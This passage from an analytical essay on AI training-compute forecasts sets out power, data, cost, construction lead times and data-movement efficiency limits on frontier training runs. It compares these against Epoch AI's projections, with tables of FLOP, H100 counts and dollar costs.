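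| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Links between sites | 4 to 20 petabits per second | 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP |
| Latency | | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

The study concludes that a run of 2e29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. Training runs would also reach that size in six years by growing fourfold a year from 5e25 FLOP. Power is the first limit they would meet, followed by chip production, and latency is the last.

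The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose GPUs needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. With all three changes, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or 6 gigawatts. Without the longer duration, it would need about 17 gigawatts.

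This comparison omits the efficiency limit. The study covers latency between chips and bandwidth between sites, but not bandwidth within a site. For a three-month run on H100s, the efficiency limit would be below nearly every range in the table and a tenth of the headline figure. The two results are compatible mainly because of the time allowed for training. Over nine months, the efficiency limit for H100s rises to 1.7e29 FLOP, close to the forecast, and newer hardware raises it further. A developer who wants to train with 2e29 FLOP in two or three months can't assume that H100s and their networks would be enough.

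Data could also run short before latency matters. The study estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a compute-optimal run of 8e28 FLOP. A run at the latency limit would process 7.3 quadrillion tokens, nearly 15 times as many. Images and video might supply the rest, or models could generate text for training. *AI in 2030* suggests that developers may exhaust public human-written text before 2027 but projects enough data of other kinds for scaling to continue until 2030.

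Very large runs may become unaffordable before they reach any technical limit. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, an H100 performs about 1.4e18 useful FLOP per hour. The table uses the 2024 rental price of $3.50 per hour.

| Run | H100 hours | Cost at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 5e26 FLOP | 350 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2e28 FLOP | 14 billion | $49 billion |
| 2e29 FLOP | 140 billion | $490 billion |
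| 1e30 FLOP | 690 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| 2e31 FLOP | 14 trillion | $49 trillion |

Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would roughly halve these costs, which is consistent with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure of over a trillion dollars for 1e30 FLOP. According to *AI in 2030*, GPU performance per dollar improves by an average of 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a 1e30 FLOP run would fall to about $500 billion by 2030. A run at the latency limit would still cost about $10 trillion, a sixth of what all the world's workers earn in a year.

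Buying a cluster costs more than using it for one run, since the same chips can train several models. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest cluster will cost about $200 billion by 2030 and that the computing for a single model will cost billions.

Construction time slows growth further. In an article on lead times, Epoch AI estimates how long developers wait between deciding on an investment and using the compute:

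| Main step | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

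Every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Investors will probably want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. On the current trend, OpenAI's stock of computing hardware would grow from over $15 billion in 2025 to a trillion dollars by about 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach a trillion around 2035. This estimate is rough, and some projects are much faster than usual. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years is typical.

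The forecasts differ in which constraint they expect to matter first, and only one of them is about data movement within a cluster.

| Forecast | Main result | First constraint | Treatment of data movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2030 study | 2e29 FLOP feasible by 2030 | power, then chips | latency and links between sites |
| *AI in 2030* | about 1e29 FLOP by 2030 | willingness to invest | lists latency as a possible bottleneck |
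| Epoch AI on lead times | trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 | uncertain returns and construction time | not among the constraints |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | efficiency falls beyond 2e28 FLOP | network and memory bandwidth | the subject of the study |

Leaving out data movement does little harm to a forecast for the next two or three years, because the available power and money allow only runs that are below the limits of current racks. The omission matters more for forecasts beyond 2030 and for any forecast that assumes very short runs.

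### Shorter runs reach the limits sooner

Both limits grow with the square of the time available, so the largest run possible in one month is a ninth the size of the largest possible in three months. The table applies this scaling to H100s, using the batch size and depth from the closed-form example.

| Duration | Efficiency limit | H100s at that limit | Power | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
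| 1 month | 2e27 FLOP | 0.8 million | 1.4 gigawatts | 2e30 FLOP |
| 2 months | 8e27 FLOP | 1.6 million | 2.8 gigawatts | 7e30 FLOP |
| 3 months | 2e28 FLOP | 2.5 million | 4.2 gigawatts | 2e31 FLOP |
| 9 months | 1.7e29 FLOP | 7.4 million | 12.5 gigawatts | 1.4e32 FLOP |

If batch size and depth grow with compute as in the baseline rules, shortening training from three months to one reduces the size of the largest feasible run slightly more, by about tenfold, because a shorter run also has a smaller batch and so a little less parallelism.

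The limit for a one-month run on H100s is only four times the size of Grok 4's run. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year from mid-2025, one-month runs would reach that limit by mid-2026, and two-month runs would reach theirs in the first half or middle of 2027.

Two months is a realistic duration for a training run, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have stabilized at around that length. Epoch AI's 2030 study projects runs of two to nine months, at the short end if progress in hardware and software accelerates and at the long end if it stalls. Faster progress would thus lower both limits by shortening runs, and slower progress would raise them.

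Shortening training from three months to one cuts the largest possible run ninefold, but it cuts the compute a given cluster provides only threefold. A run on that cluster is therefore three times closer to the limit. A developer could train efficiently on a million H100s for three months, but a cluster that size would exceed the limit for a one-month run.

### Compute that doesn't go into one run

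The limits apply to a single pretraining run, while many forecasts concern a developer's total compute. Two runs of 1e28 FLOP use as much compute as one of 2e28, but each needs only half as many GPUs over the same three months. If the two runs use separate parts of a cluster, they don't exchange data with each other.

The largest run gets only a modest part of the total compute. Final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on R&D compute, according to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *AI in 2030* finds that inference, the use of trained models, has received 60 to 80% of the compute that large developers divide between training and inference.

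Suppose a developer uses 30% of its compute for research and training, and a third of that for one final run. The final run then gets 10% of the total, so the developer could use 2e29 FLOP in three months before this run reached the efficiency limit of 2e28 FLOP for H100s. A forecast of total compute can therefore be well above 2e28 FLOP without conflicting with the limit.

The same shares also leave room for the largest run to grow faster than the developer's total compute. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI expects that training compute could continue to grow fivefold a year for another one or two years in this way, even if investment slows. Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of all operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI obtained all the rest, its compute would grow only seven- to tenfold,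 which is less than two years of growth at the recent rate.

The projections start from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, which includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Developers have considerably raised reinforcement learning's share of training compute since the first reasoning models. If half of Grok 4's compute went to it, the pretraining run used 2.5e26 FLOP, and pretraining would reach each limit five or six months later than the table of dates shows. Reinforcement learning has its own constraint, the time models take to generate answers.

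Generating training data also reduces the share of a compute budget that goes to the training run. Epoch AI's 2030 study estimates that a model could generate the data for a successor trained with ten times as much compute, and that this would take about as much compute as training the successor. A budget of 2e29 FLOP would then leave 1e29 FLOP for the training run. The other half would go to generating text, which many separate copies of the model can do without exchanging gradients.

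A limit on training could also lead developers to spend more on inference. *AI in 2030* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can do about as well if it uses ten times as much compute to answer each question. A developer who can't train efficiently beyond 2e28 FLOP could therefore keep improving results for a while by using more compute per answer. This becomes expensive with many users, because the developer pays for the extra compute with every answer but pays for training only once.
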